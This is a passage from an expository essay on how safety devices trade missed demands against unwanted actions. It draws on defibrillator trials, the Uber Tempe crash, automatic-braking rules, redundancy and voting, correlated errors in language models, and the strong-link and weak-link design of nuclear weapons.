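| Never acts | 100% | 0 | 1,000 |
| Means 3 apart, midpoint threshold | 6.7% | 66,800 | 66,900 |
| Means 3 apart, best threshold | 79% | 72 | 860 |
| Means 6 apart, best threshold | 3% | 17 | 49 |

With the weaker evidence, a component with its threshold at the midpoint does 67 times as much harm as having no component. At its best threshold it is only slightly better than having no component, and it misses four demands in five, even though a miss does 1,000 times as much harm as a false alarm. Better evidence helps far more than a better threshold. Even with means 6 apart, a component at its best threshold acts about 17 times without a demand for every demand that occurs. A user who sees mostly false alarms may therefore wrongly conclude that somebody set the device badly.

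Taken literally, "never" means that an unwanted action has infinite cost, so the threshold is infinite and the component never acts. If "always" is also literal, the cost ratio is infinity divided by infinity and the formula gives no threshold. A designer therefore needs a finite ratio, which engineers usually supply by setting a numerical limit for each error.

Rates per decision can also mislead when a component decides very often. One unwanted action per million idle decisions adds up to 1,000 over a billion. A braking system that checks the road ten times a second makes a million decisions in about 28 hours of driving, so at that rate it would average one unwanted activation every 28 hours. Successive decisions are not independent, so the errors would tend to cluster and a driver would notice fewer separate events, but the average would be the same. At the same error rate, an AI service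 that checks a billion harmless requests for dangerous ones would wrongly flag about 1,000.

### Defibrillators that waited longer

A large medical trial has tested the effect of raising a device's threshold. An implantable defibrillator monitors the heart and treats dangerous fast rhythms from the lower chambers with a burst of rapid pacing or a shock. It detects these rhythms largely by heart rate, which can also be high during exercise or because of a less dangerous rhythm from the upper chambers. Cardiologists call treatment in such cases "inappropriate therapy".

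For years, doctors preferred defibrillator settings that detected fast heart rhythms quickly and at fairly low rates. *Outcomes Following Standardized Implantable Cardioverter-defibrillator Reprogramming* explains that they believed rapid treatment was necessary to prevent sudden death, although these settings increased inappropriate shocks.

Arthur Moss and colleagues tested this belief in the MADIT-RIT trial, published in 2012 as *Reduction in Inappropriate Therapy and Mortality through ICD Programming*. They randomly assigned 1,500 patients to one of three device settings. With the conventional setting, the device treated heart rates of 170 beats a minute or more after 2.5 seconds, or after one second if the rate was above 200. The high-rate setting raised the minimum to 200. The delayed setting kept the minimum at 170 but waited 60 seconds before treating rates below 200, and 12 seconds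 for rates between 200 and 249.

Over an average of 1.4 years, the risk of a first inappropriate therapy was 79 per cent lower with the high-rate setting than with conventional programming, and 76 per cent lower with the delayed one. The risk of death was 55 per cent lower with the high-rate setting, though the data were consistent with a reduction anywhere between 15 and 76 per cent. It was 44 per cent lower with the delayed setting, but that result narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance.

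The stricter trigger reduced both unwanted actions and deaths, which is consistent with the tradeoff because fewer deaths don't mean fewer misses. Total deaths include those from misses and those from needless treatment, so they are a rough measure of the combined harm from both errors. If the old threshold was too low, raising it reduces that harm even while misses increase. Bruce Wilkoff of the Cleveland Clinic read the trial this way in an accompanying editorial. Stuart, in *AHA*, quotes his advice to wait for certainty before treating, which Wilkoff expected to cause "systematic underdetection of some important arrhythmias" but to improve survival overall.

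The trial also showed that doctors had been defining a demand too broadly. Appropriate therapies, the treatments of dangerous kinds of rhythm, also fell, with no increase in harm. The American College of Cardiology's *Multicenter Automatic Defibrillator Implantation Trial–Reduce Inappropriate Therapy* (2012) suggests that many of the slower rhythms stop by themselves. Some treatments that had looked correct under the old settings were therefore unnecessary. A delay helps to identify these cases because a rhythm that has lasted 12 seconds is better evidence of danger than one that has lasted two. Besides raising the threshold, the delayed setting gave the device more evidence, at the expense of postponing treatment.

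It is less clear why deaths fell. One possible reason is that an unnecessary shock can itself set off a dangerous rhythm that does need treatment. The American College of Cardiology also raises the possibility that the pacing bursts do harm, and calls the results "hypothesis generating". *Mortality Reduction In Relation To ICD Programming In MADIT-RIT*, a follow-up analysis by Ruwald, Schuger and colleagues, still described the cause as incompletely evaluated. Boston Scientific, which makes defibrillators, funded the trial. The reduction in inappropriate therapy is large enough to be convincing, but the size of the effect on deaths is much less certain.

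Later work supports the less aggressive settings. The reprogramming article reports that patients whose devices had higher detection cutoffs fainted about as often as others and had a lower risk of death. *Reducing inappropriate and unnecessary implantable cardioverter-defibrillator therapy* reports that modern programming has brought inappropriate shocks down to 7 per cent of patients in four years, and proposes asking patients for confirmation through a phone app. An answer would show that the patient is still conscious, which heart rate doesn't.

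### The Uber crash in Tempe

In automatic braking, waiting for better evidence can leave too little time to brake. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo running Uber's experimental self-driving software struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to the federal accident report, the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car's radar first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact.

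Over the next four seconds the software switched several times between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. At each switch it discarded the record of where she had been, so it never correctly predicted that she would walk into the car's path. It detected an emergency only 1.2 seconds before the impact. By then, stopping in time would have required harder braking than the software's limit of 7 metres per second squared, about 0.7 times the acceleration of gravity.

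Uber had programmed the software to suppress braking for one second in such an emergency. During this "action suppression", the software would check the hazard and look for another path, or the operator could take over. The software did not warn the operator when the second began. Uber told investigators it was worried that false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently.

When that second ended, the car was 0.2 seconds from impact. The software still could not avoid the collision within its braking limit, and Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make an impact less severe. The software sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The car hit the woman at 39 miles an hour.

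Suppression works like a higher threshold because it requires the signs of danger to persist for a second. Many false alarms would disappear in that time, so the wait does improve the evidence. The NTSB accepted that a short suppression may be technically reasonable in a system still under development, but here it used up five-sixths of the time left before impact. The software was also designed not to brake hard if braking could only make the impact milder. That is harder to defend as protection against false alarms, because the software responded with only a gentle slowdown even after a full second of persistent danger had strengthened the evidence.

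The cost formula helps explain Uber's threshold. The company relied on the operator to brake in an emergency. If an attentive person catches most of the software's misses, each miss does much less harm on average, so the threshold can be higher. But the operator was streaming a video on her phone and looked down for five of the last six seconds before the crash. Investigators estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react. They named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and also blamed Uber's weak safety culture, including its failure to guard against operators losing attention.

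The Volvo had its own emergency braking, but Uber's engineers had set it to switch off whenever their software was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no way to prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements, assuming ideal sensors. Its braking avoided the collision in 17 and slowed the car to below 10 miles an hour in the other three. In a closed-course test by Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, a standard model of the car either avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed sharply before hitting it.

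Uber could have had fewer misses without more false alarms, because its software threw away useful evidence each time it reclassified the woman. After the crash, the company made the software keep an object's history, moved its radars to another frequency so that Volvo's braking could stay on, and gradually removed the suppression. Keeping the history improves the evidence, so it can reduce both errors. Removing the suppression changes the threshold, which reduces misses but brings back the false alarms that the suppression was meant to prevent, unless something else prevents them.

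### Testing automatic brakes for both errors

Uber had reason to worry about false alarms. If a car brakes hard on a clear road, the driver behind may run into it. Many truck drivers have complained to regulators about false activations, according to *NHTSA*, an article in the truckers' magazine Land Line. Their examples included braking for the shadow of an overpass and for guardrails on a curve. In May 2023 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation of certain Freightliner trucks after 18 complaints of braking with no obstacle ahead. Some of the trucks had stopped completely in a traffic lane. The complaints show that the error happens but not how often, because nobody knows how many false activations went unreported.

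In May 2024 NHTSA issued FMVSS 127, a braking standard for new cars and light trucks that includes tests for both errors. According to the National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, a car must avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at speeds up to 62 miles an hour, and must brake automatically at speeds up to 90 miles an hour when a collision with a vehicle is imminent. It must also detect pedestrians in daylight and in darkness. NHTSA estimated that the standard would save at least 360 lives and prevent more than 24,000 injuries a year.

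The standard tests for unwanted braking in two scenarios. Testers drive the car at 50 miles an hour over a steel plate, like those that cover road works, and then between two parked cars. The car fails if it brakes at least 0.25 g harder than it would from the driver's braking alone. These scenarios are sensible because metal on the road and cars beside it are known to produce misleading signals. But the tests can't show that false activations are rare in ordinary traffic, where shadows, curves and bridges produce signals that the tests leave out.

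Americans drive about three trillion miles a year. If every vehicle braked hard without reason once every 100,000 miles, there would be about 30 million such events a year. If more than one in 1,250 of them injured somebody, the injuries would outnumber those the standard is meant to prevent. The rate of false braking here is assumed, but a handful of test-track runs could not rule it out.

High speeds also make the decision harder, because it has to come earlier. A car that brakes at 0.9 g can wait until 0.8 seconds before hitting a stationary obstacle at 31 miles an hour, but must start braking 1.6 seconds before impact at 62 miles an hour. At that point the driver still has time to steer away, or the obstacle may move, so situations that would have ended harmlessly are harder to tell from real emergencies. A rule that requires full avoidance at higher speeds pushes the manufacturer towards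 a lower threshold or better sensors.

Carmakers made a version of this complaint. In November 2024 NHTSA corrected some details of the standard but rejected their other requests. John Bozzella, the head of the industry's main association, called the outcome "disastrous" and predicted that the rule would endlessly frustrate drivers without really improving safety. The association challenged the rule in court in January 2025, and the court paused the case the next month while the new administration reviewed the rule.

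On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed giving manufacturers two more years to comply with its automatic emergency braking mandate. NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* describes a proposed rule, open to comment for 60 days after formal publication, although its headline presents the change as settled. The rule would move the deadline for major manufacturers from September 2029 to September 2031, and for small ones from 2030 to 2032. The existing dates stand unless the agency completes the process, as *NHTSA Proposes Delaying Mandatory Automatic Emergency Braking Requirements Until 2031* (Jacob, 2026) points out.

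NHTSA attributes the delay mainly to misses, since 2025 models did not consistently avoid contact at high speed or in poor light in preliminary tests. But the agency has also reopened the question of false alarms by asking for data on false-positive braking and the dangers of unexpected braking.

Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026) calls the delay unnecessary and dangerous. The group, an alliance of safety organisations and insurers, argues that manufacturers already had more than five years to comply and that 90 per cent of new cars have some form of automatic braking. That figure includes cars that might not pass the tests at 62 miles an hour or in the dark.

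## What several components can do that one cannot

A braking system that already makes the best use of its evidence can reduce false alarms only by missing more emergencies. Adding a second or third system gives the car more evidence and lets the designer choose how many systems must agree before the car brakes.

### Two or three components

Suppose that each component fails to act in 1 per cent of the situations where it should act, and acts in 1 per cent of those where it should not. Suppose also that the components err independently, so that an error by one does not make an error by another more likely.

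If either of two components can trigger the action, the pair misses a demand only when both miss it, which has a chance of 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.01 per cent. But the pair acts without a demand whenever at least one component does, which has a chance of 1 − 0.99², or 1.99 per cent. If both components must agree, the two figures swap. Either way, one error becomes more likely, as it does when a designer moves a threshold, but it only about doubles, while the other falls to a hundredth of a single component's rate.

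With three components, the designer can require any two to agree. The system then misses a demand if exactly two components miss it or all three do:

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ = 0.0298%.

The same calculation gives the rate of unwanted action, so both error rates fall to about 0.03 per cent. The lower bound on the two errors still holds, but it now depends on the combined evidence from all three components, which separates demands from idle situations much better than the evidence from one.

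The right arrangement depends on which error does more harm. Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* describes a Swedish railway system around Gothenburg that ran two programs and turned the signals red if their results differed. Trains therefore stopped if either program's result required it. Like a train's air brakes, this arrangement causes some unwanted stops but reduces the chance of missing a necessary one.

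Refineries and chemical plants use the same arrangements in their shutdown systems, which close valves or stop pumps when, for example, the pressure gets too high. Two international standards, IEC 61508 for electronic safety systems in general and IEC 61511 for the process industries, grade a safety function by its dangerous failures. For a function that rarely has to act, the grade depends on how often it fails to act when needed. At the second of the four levels, that may be between one time in 1,000 and one in 100. The standards have no matching scale for unwanted shutdowns, or spurious trips, although designers using IEC 61511 are supposed to specify how many the plant can tolerate.

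Spurious trips stop production and may tempt operators who see many of them to bypass the system. Restarting a plant is also one of the riskier things its operators do. If either of two sensors can shut the plant down, the designer meets the target for misses more easily, but faulty sensors cause about twice as many trips as a single sensor would. Two-out-of-three voting avoids these extra trips and lets technicians remove one sensor for repair while the other two keep working.

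### Good circuits from bad relays

Majority voting reduces both errors only if each component is right more than half the time, both when there is a demand and when there isn't. Edward Moore and Claude Shannon found a way around this limit by studying relays, which are switches that close when current flows through a coil. A bad relay sometimes stays open when the coil has current (a miss) and sometimes closes when it has none (an unwanted action).

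Moore and Shannon's *Reliable circuits using less reliable relays* (1956) showed that a designer can make a circuit as reliable as they like by properly connecting enough unreliable relays. The relays must fail independently, and each must be more likely to close when it should than when it should not.

Two relays in series pass current only if both close, and two in parallel pass current if either does. Combining the two arrangements helps with both errors. Take four relays, arranged as two parallel branches with two relays in series on each. If each relay closes with probability *p*, a branch conducts with probability *p*², and the whole network conducts with probability

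*h*(*p*) = 1 − (1 − *p*²)².

Suppose a relay closes 90 per cent of the time when it should and 10 per cent of the time when it should not. The designer can replace it with the four-relay network, then replace each of those four relays with another such network, and so on:

| Relays | Fails to close when it should | Closes when it should not |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 4 | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| 16 | 0.50% | 0.08% |
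| 64 | 0.01% | 0.0001% |

This works because *h*(*p*) is smaller than *p* when *p* is below about 0.618 and larger than *p* when it is above. Each round therefore pushes a low probability towards 0 and a high one towards 1. The relay's two probabilities only have to start on opposite sides of 0.618.

If the two closing probabilities don't lie on opposite sides of the four-relay network's threshold, the designer can first shift them by wiring relays in parallel. Suppose a relay closes 30 per cent of the time when it should and 20 per cent of the time when it should not. Three of these in parallel close 66 per cent and 49 per cent of the time, which puts the two figures on opposite sides of the threshold. Applying the four-relay network eight times then reduces failures to close to 0.04 per cent and makes unwanted closing extremely rare. The circuit needs nearly 200,000 relays. No number of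 relays would help if each closed equally often with and without current, because its position would carry no information about the coil.

The impossibility in the earlier sections applies to a single component with a fixed body of evidence. A system of several components can reduce both errors below any limit above zero if the components fail independently and the designer has room and time for enough of them.

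The parts that combine the votes also have to work. The mathematician John von Neumann had already proposed a "majority organ", a part that takes the result most of several identical machines agree on. If that part makes a mistake once in a thousand decisions, adding more machines won't bring the system's error rate much below one in a thousand. Downer (2009), in *When Failure is an Option*, points out that designers can't solve this by duplicating the part that manages the duplicates, because the new set would need managing too. They have to make it simple and hope it is reliable.

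### One cause, several failures

Independence is the hardest condition to meet. Suppose that a tenth of each component's errors come from a cause that affects all the components at once. Each component still has an error rate of 1 per cent, but 0.1 points of that are shared and 0.9 are its own. With two-out-of-three voting, each error rate for the system is then about

0.1% + 3 × (0.9%)² ≈ 0.12%.

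That is about four times the rate with independent failures, and almost all of it comes from the shared cause. Adding components barely lowers it. A system of five components, three of which must agree, has an error rate of 0.001 per cent if failures are independent, but 0.10 per cent if a tenth of them are shared. NASA's *Common Cause Failures Dominate and Defeat Redundancy* states the general rule that no amount of redundancy can reduce the total probability of failure below that of a common-cause failure.

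Aircraft and rockets have had several such failures. In June 1982, a British Airways Boeing 747 lost all four engines over the Indian Ocean after flying into volcanic ash. The engines restarted after it glided out of the cloud. According to Downer, the industry had considered a four-engine failure so unlikely that it taught pilots to treat signs of one as an instrument fault. In July 1989, the tail engine of a DC-10 exploded, and fragments cut all three hydraulic systems that moved the aircraft's controls. In 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket broke up after its guidance computer and an identical backup shut down within milliseconds of each other, both because of a number too large for them to handle.

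These were all failures to act. For unwanted actions, the shared portion may be much larger than a tenth, because anything that imitates a demand can affect every sensor that measures the same quantity. Three radars at Thule would all have picked up the rising moon. If the Mark 39 bomb had carried three sets of safing pins on lanyards, the aircraft's break-up would probably have pulled out all three.

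### Programs written separately

Copies of a program share all its mistakes. Software engineers have tried to avoid this with N-version programming, in which separate teams write programs to the same specification and a voter takes the majority result. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) dates the proposal to 1978. Supporters of the method assumed that programs written independently would also fail independently, and in 1986 Knight and Leveson published an experiment that tested this assumption.

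Knight and Leveson asked students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, to write a program for a simple anti-missile system that would analyse simulated radar echoes and decide whether to launch an interceptor. The students were not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass 200 randomly generated tests before entering the experiment. Each was given a different set, because shared tests could have removed the same faults from every program. Knight and Leveson then ran the 27 finished programs on a million further cases and checked the results against another program, which had already been through several million tests.

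Six of the 27 programs never failed, and even the worst failed in less than 1 per cent of cases. But in 1,255 cases, at least two programs failed together. If the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates, there would have been only about 126 such cases. In two cases, eight programs failed together.

Some of the shared faults were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is correct in exact arithmetic but not at limited precision. Others forgot, when checking whether three points lay on a straight line, that the angle between them could be 180 degrees as well as zero. Programs from both universities shared faults, and the one by the most experienced real-time programmer contained several of them. One explanation Knight and Leveson offered is that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so different people go wrong in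 the same places.

Voting would still have been worthwhile. The published counts imply that a single program failed in about 700 cases per million on average, while at least two of three programs picked at random from the 27 would fail together in about 37. Voting among three would therefore have made failures about 19 times rarer, compared with more than 600 times rarer if the programs had failed independently.

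The experiment used one small problem, and most of the programmers had less than a year of experience outside their degrees. It also counted a program as failing if any of 241 results was wrong, and most of those results were intermediate steps. The totals therefore don't show how often a program would have launched an interceptor by mistake or failed to launch one. Some supporters of N-version programming attacked the study. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of misdescribing it. They had concluded only that the method may be less reliable than calculations based on independence predict, not that it never works.

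Engineers who need extreme reliability can't measure how often two programs fail together, because showing that this happens less than once in a billion cases would require running billions of cases. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, conclude that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at that level, and that no other argument for independence is strong enough to replace experiments.

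### Language models that make the same mistakes

Writing several versions of a program used to cost several times as much as writing one. Language models have made programs much cheaper to write, and The Shape of Code reports that people have started generating many versions from the same specification. How much this helps depends on whether different models make different mistakes.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of hundreds of models to multiple-choice questions. For each pair of models, they looked only at the questions that both had got wrong and counted how often the two had picked the same wrong answer:

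| Source of the answers | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| Stanford's Helm leaderboard | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

Models from the same company agreed more, as did models with the same underlying architecture. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even after the researchers accounted for company and architecture. Kim and colleagues point out that Goel and colleagues found the same pattern in 2025 with a different measure. If this pattern continues, replacing a set of models with more accurate ones will mean that each model errs less often, but that their remaining errors overlap more.

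The comparison with random picks exaggerates the problem somewhat. Some wrong answers are more plausible than others, so two models with nothing in common could still choose the same one. The measure also leaves out how often two models are wrong on the same question. That rate is what matters for components that either act or do not, because two of them that are both wrong have made the same mistake. The results are good evidence that different models are not independent, but nobody can use them directly in the formula for two-out-of-three voting. If half of the errors had a shared cause, voting among three models would only halve the error rate.

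The researchers also simulated a job market, where the overlap has a more direct effect. Each employer used a randomly chosen model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. If the rankings had been random and unrelated, only about 0.3 per cent of applicants would have failed to get an interview from any of 20 employers. With the language models, about 20 per cent failed. Some of this agreement is presumably justified, since a weak applicant should rank low everywhere, but it means that applying to 20 employers gave these applicants far fewer than 20 separate chances.

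Overlapping errors also matter when one model checks another. Kim and colleagues had each model mark other models' answers against its own. The markers overrated less accurate models, because a wrong answer counted as correct whenever the marker had made the same mistake. The effect was often strongest for models from the marker's own company.

### More guards, less security

People are even less independent than machines, because they know about each other. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many experts wanted more guards at American nuclear sites. Scott Sagan warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that extra guards could make the sites less secure, and gave three reasons.

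An extra component can introduce a new shared cause of failure. Sagan's example was an aircraft engine, which can keep the plane flying if the others stop but can also explode and destroy them. He assumed that 40 per cent of engine failures destroy the other engines. If each engine also has a 1 per cent chance of failing on a flight, which is much higher than for real engines, a plane with one engine loses all power 1 per cent of the time. A second engine lowers this to 0.8 per cent, but a third raises it to 1.2 per cent. Adding guards carries a similar risk, because any new recruit could be an insider who helps the attackers.

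Sagan's second reason was shirking, since people may make less effort if they believe somebody else will deal with a problem. The third was overconfidence, because people who feel protected may take bigger risks. Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* reproduces a passage in which Sagan applied this to the space shuttle Challenger. A joint in the shuttle's booster rocket had two rubber seals. On the night before the launch in January 1986, four senior managers at the rocket's manufacturer first favoured a delay because of the cold, but changed their minds after an official reminded them of the second seal. The cold stiffened both seals, and the shuttle exploded. Other writers put more blame on pressure to launch or on NASA's habit of accepting known risks, so confidence in the second seal is at most part of the explanation.

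In *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, Bunn (2004) accepted that guards affect each other's performance but argued that this doesn't settle how many a site needs. Nobody had published data on the strength of Sagan's effects, and the answer depends heavily on the assumptions. In Sagan's model of shirking, a lone guard is 75 per cent effective, and each additional guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. The force peaks at 84 per cent with two guards and is useless with six. Bunn changed one assumption, so that each new guard multiplied everyone's effectiveness by 0.85. The force then reaches about 92 per cent with five guards and declines slowly as more are added. With a multiplier of 0.95, it gets close to 100 per cent and stays there as many more guards are added.

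Bunn also argued that a larger guard force can protect better against insiders. One traitor among five guards facing three attackers is a disaster, but one among 20 may make little difference. With more people, a site can also require two guards to be present for any critical task, so that no insider can cause a catastrophe alone. This is a human version of requiring both components to agree. He suggested using mock attacks to measure how a force's performance changes with its size.

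Other replies were harsher. Yellman (2006), in *Redundancy in Designs*, thought that Sagan had overemphasised the pitfalls, and Apostolakis (2004), in *Redundancy and nuclear security*, thought redundancy had little relevance to nuclear security. Ghaffarzadegan, in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a guard force and found that insiders could make hiring more guards backfire, while shirking wasted effort and made the insider problem worse. Overconfidence alone did not backfire, but it left the force more exposed to insiders. Because he built the simulation from Sagan's hypotheses, it shows that they are consistent with each other, but not that real guards behave this way.

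Sagan's examples show that adding components can be harmful, but not that it usually is, and designers can guard against shared causes of failure. Brewer's slides list Sandia's methods for keeping failures independent, including physical separation, different materials, different energy sources and different design teams. Separate reviewers, with their own funding and managers, look for overlooked connections between the designs.

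The slides don't measure how much each method helps, but Knight and Leveson's experiment suggests that separate teams are not enough. Their programmers worked apart, in two universities, and still made the same mistakes. Knight and Leveson noted that hardware engineers create diversity deliberately, by looking for particular causes that could defeat several parts at once and changing the design to remove them. For example, a blocked pipe in a chemical plant may disable every pressure sensor connected to it. Another pressure sensor on the same pipe wouldn't protect against the blockage, even if a second team built it, but a temperature sensor elsewhere on the vessel might.

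## How nuclear weapon designers reduced both errors

Engineers can remove a shared cause of failure only if they have thought of it. Around 1969, Sandia's safety specialists tried to find every way a weapon's electrical system could go wrong. To keep secret drawings from a contractor, they used the wiring diagram of an imaginary electric stove, with switching much like an early weapon's, and named the project HOTPOINT. According to Stevens, trial runs on Sandia's fastest scientific computer turned up so many possible failure paths that nobody could have examined them all.

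Estimating the risk looked no more promising. Military contractors used fault trees, diagrams that trace an accident back to the combinations of faults that could cause it, and usually arrived at probabilities of one in ten billion or less. No accident statistics could support such figures. Stevens, who ran Sandia's new safety department, asked his staff for an approach that did not depend on probabilities. He wanted to lay the safety hardware on a table, state how each part would behave in an accident, and invite sceptics to show that he was wrong.

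The staff therefore switched from asking how a whole system would behave in a fire to asking whether it would behave "in the way we have predicted beforehand", which requires only a few parts to be predictable. By mid-1969 they had worked out the idea of strong links and weak links, and presented it to the Defense Department in 1970.

Experiments then showed one reason why ordinary circuits behave unpredictably in accidents. Sandia heated the plastics and circuit boards commonly used in weapons, hoping to write a handbook on their behaviour. Within a certain temperature range, the plastic insulation chars and starts to conduct electricity. By early 1972 the researchers expected short circuits in every kind of board they had tested, so they could not rely on a circuit diagram to predict where current would flow in a burning weapon.

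### Incompatibility, isolation and inoperability

Sandia's method combines three principles. One is *incompatibility*, which Donnell defines as the use of energy or information "that will not be duplicated inadvertently". The arm/safe switch at Goldsboro did not meet this definition because it responded to ordinary direct current. In the late 1960s Robert Peurifoy proposed switches that would respond only to a unique signal.

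A unique signal is a sequence of events. Suppose each event is either A or B, and damaged wiring produces the two at random. A switch that needs one particular event would then operate by accident half the time, while one that needs a particular sequence of 20 events would do so about once in a million times.

A longer sequence also gives a genuine signal more chances to arrive garbled, but this risk grows much more slowly than the chance of an accidental match falls. If each event has a one-in-100,000 chance of going wrong, a sequence of 20 fails about once in 5,000 attempts. Adding another event halves the chance of an accidental match and adds only one in 100,000 to the chance of a miss. These invented figures show why a pattern is a much better trigger than a voltage.

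Faults in damaged wiring are not random and may produce a steady voltage or a regular pulse, so designers avoid signal patterns with obvious regularities. Brewer adds that no part of the system should store the information that shows human intent before a person supplies it. If a device next to the switch held the whole sequence in memory, a single fault could release the sequence. The unique signal protects against accidents and is not a password. Designers use permissive action links to protect against people who lack authority.

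*Isolation* keeps dangerous energy away from the parts that a nuclear detonation requires. Designers put those parts inside a barrier and call the space within it the exclusion region. The barrier needs an opening for the energy that fires the weapon, because without one the bomb would be safe but useless. A strong link, a switch that stays locked until it receives its unique signal, covers that opening.

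Donnell acknowledges that every barrier leaks a little. Incompatibility helps with this too, because the firing system needs a form of electrical energy that aircraft wiring and other common sources do not supply. The designer can then work out how much leakage is harmless, so the barrier doesn't have to be perfect.

*Inoperability* covers the accidents that destroy the barrier. A weak link is a part that the weapon cannot detonate without, and designers build it to fail permanently before the barrier does. Its failure depends on a basic property of a material, such as its melting point, so it needs no sensor, battery or decision. A sensor that detected a fire and disabled the weapon would have its own misses and false alarms.

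Brewer sets out the order in which designers apply the principles:

1. Make the weapon incompatible with everything except the intended sequence of energy and signals.
2. Isolate any part that unintended energy could still operate.
3. Where the isolation would also block the intended energy, install a strong link.
4. Where any of these protections could fail, add a weak link that fails first.

### An authorised use and a fire

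When the crew of an aircraft carrying a modern bomb receives a valid order, a crew member deliberately sends the unique signal that shows intent, and one strong link lets energy through. A second strong link still blocks the path. Mello (1995), in *Nuclear Weapons Safety*, quotes a description of this arrangement by an expert panel that the physicist Sidney Drell chaired for Congress in 1990. The second link lets energy through only when the weapon's surroundings match the correct flight path. Once the bomb falls as planned, this happens and the firing system receives power. The bomb detonates because nothing has damaged the weak link.

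The two strong links guard against different mistakes. If the aircraft broke up in the air, the bomb's fall might unlock the link that responds to flight, but the link that requires a signal of intent would still block the energy because nobody had sent that signal. If a crew member sent the signal by mistake while the aircraft was parked, the flight link would still block the energy because the bomb had not flown.

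An aircraft carrying nuclear weapons can catch fire on the ground. In December 1964, a B-58 bomber slid off an icy taxiway during an exercise at Bunker Hill air base in Indiana. Its landing gear struck a concrete manhole box, and the aircraft caught fire. It was carrying five nuclear weapons that predated Sandia's weak links, and parts of them burned. The contamination stayed close to the crash.

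In the same fire, the insulation on a modern weapon's wiring might char and let current stray, but both strong links would remain locked because neither had received its signal. As the weapon grew hotter, the weak link would fail permanently. The barrier might fail later and let electricity into the exclusion region, but by then the firing system would no longer work.

The fire could still burn or explode the weapon's conventional explosive and scatter plutonium. Strong and weak links control electricity, so they offer no protection when heat or impact sets off the explosive directly. To deal with that danger, designers also require the weapon to be *one-point safe*, meaning that an explosion starting at any single point produces almost no nuclear yield.

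### Why the weapon may stop working

The military requirements distinguish between normal and abnormal environments. In a normal environment, such as storage, transport or the intended flight, the weapon has to stay both safe and reliable. In an abnormal one, such as a crash or fire, it has to stay safe but may stop working. Donnell dates Sandia's use of this distinction to around 1970. Engineers realised that they could assure safety if there was some level of severity at which the weapon "could no longer work".

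The table shows what this permits as a fire gets hotter. "Safe" here means that the firing system cannot cause a nuclear detonation.

| Heat | Weak link | Barrier | Weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary service | Intact | Holds | Safe and usable |
| Moderate fire | May have failed | Holds | Safe, perhaps unusable |
| Severe fire | Has failed | Holds | Safe and unusable |
| Extreme fire | Has failed | May have failed | Safe and unusable |

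The weapon is safe in every row as long as the weak link fails before the barrier, so the designer doesn't need to know how hot the fire will get. This is a great advantage when nobody can list all possible accidents. Donnell recommends assuming that fire, crushing, shock and stray electricity may all occur in one accident, either together or in the worst possible order.

A weak link is designed to fail in an accident severe enough to threaten the barrier. If it fails during ordinary service, a working weapon becomes a dud, and if it outlasts the barrier, the weapon may detonate. Designers therefore set a threshold when they choose the temperature at which the link fails, and a lower temperature favours "never" over "always".

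This threshold is unusually easy to set, because either outcome is acceptable across a wide range of temperatures. Suppose, using hypothetical figures, that temperatures in ordinary service never exceed 100 degrees and that the barrier holds up to 500. A designer can choose a weak link that fails at 300 degrees on average, with a standard deviation of 20. To cause either error, a weak link would have to fail at a temperature ten standard deviations from the average.

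If the armed services also wanted the weapon to work in fires of up to 460 degrees, the weak link would have to fail between 460 and 500 degrees. An average failure point of 480 would be only one standard deviation from each limit. About 16 per cent of weapons would be duds at 460 degrees, and about 16 per cent would still have a working weak link at 500. Giving up reliability in fires lets the designer achieve both reliability in ordinary service and safety in fires. In terms of the earlier bound, the weak link then only has to distinguish ordinary service from a fire that threatens the barrier, and these two situations produce almost completely different evidence.

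The bell curve is again unreliable so far from the average, because a factory might, for example, use the wrong material. A flame that heated the barrier much faster than the weak link could also make the barrier fail first. Sandia therefore marks the features that safety depends on and controls their manufacture and any design changes more strictly. A weak link that responds to heat gives no assurance about crushing, so designers need a separate argument for each kind of damage.

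Some devices have no situation in which failure is acceptable. A fire pump has to work in a fire, so its designer cannot prevent unwanted starts by letting heat destroy it. Even a bomb designed to fail in a fire might fail when its crew still wanted it to work, such as when a bomber caught fire on the way to a target in wartime. The stockpile-to-target sequence, a military document that lists the environments a weapon will meet, specifies which of these count as normal, so whoever writes it decides how far to relax the "always" requirement.

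A weak link prevents a nuclear detonation without an explosion. Stevens considered a more violent alternative, a built-in mechanism that would have deliberately set off the conventional explosive in a severe accident, or when somebody tried to bypass the controls, so that the weapon could no longer produce a nuclear explosion. That would have scattered plutonium. He asked a small group how large a risk of contamination the public would accept in return, and the group concluded that any suitable goal would put intolerable constraints on weapon design.

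### One in a billion and one in a million

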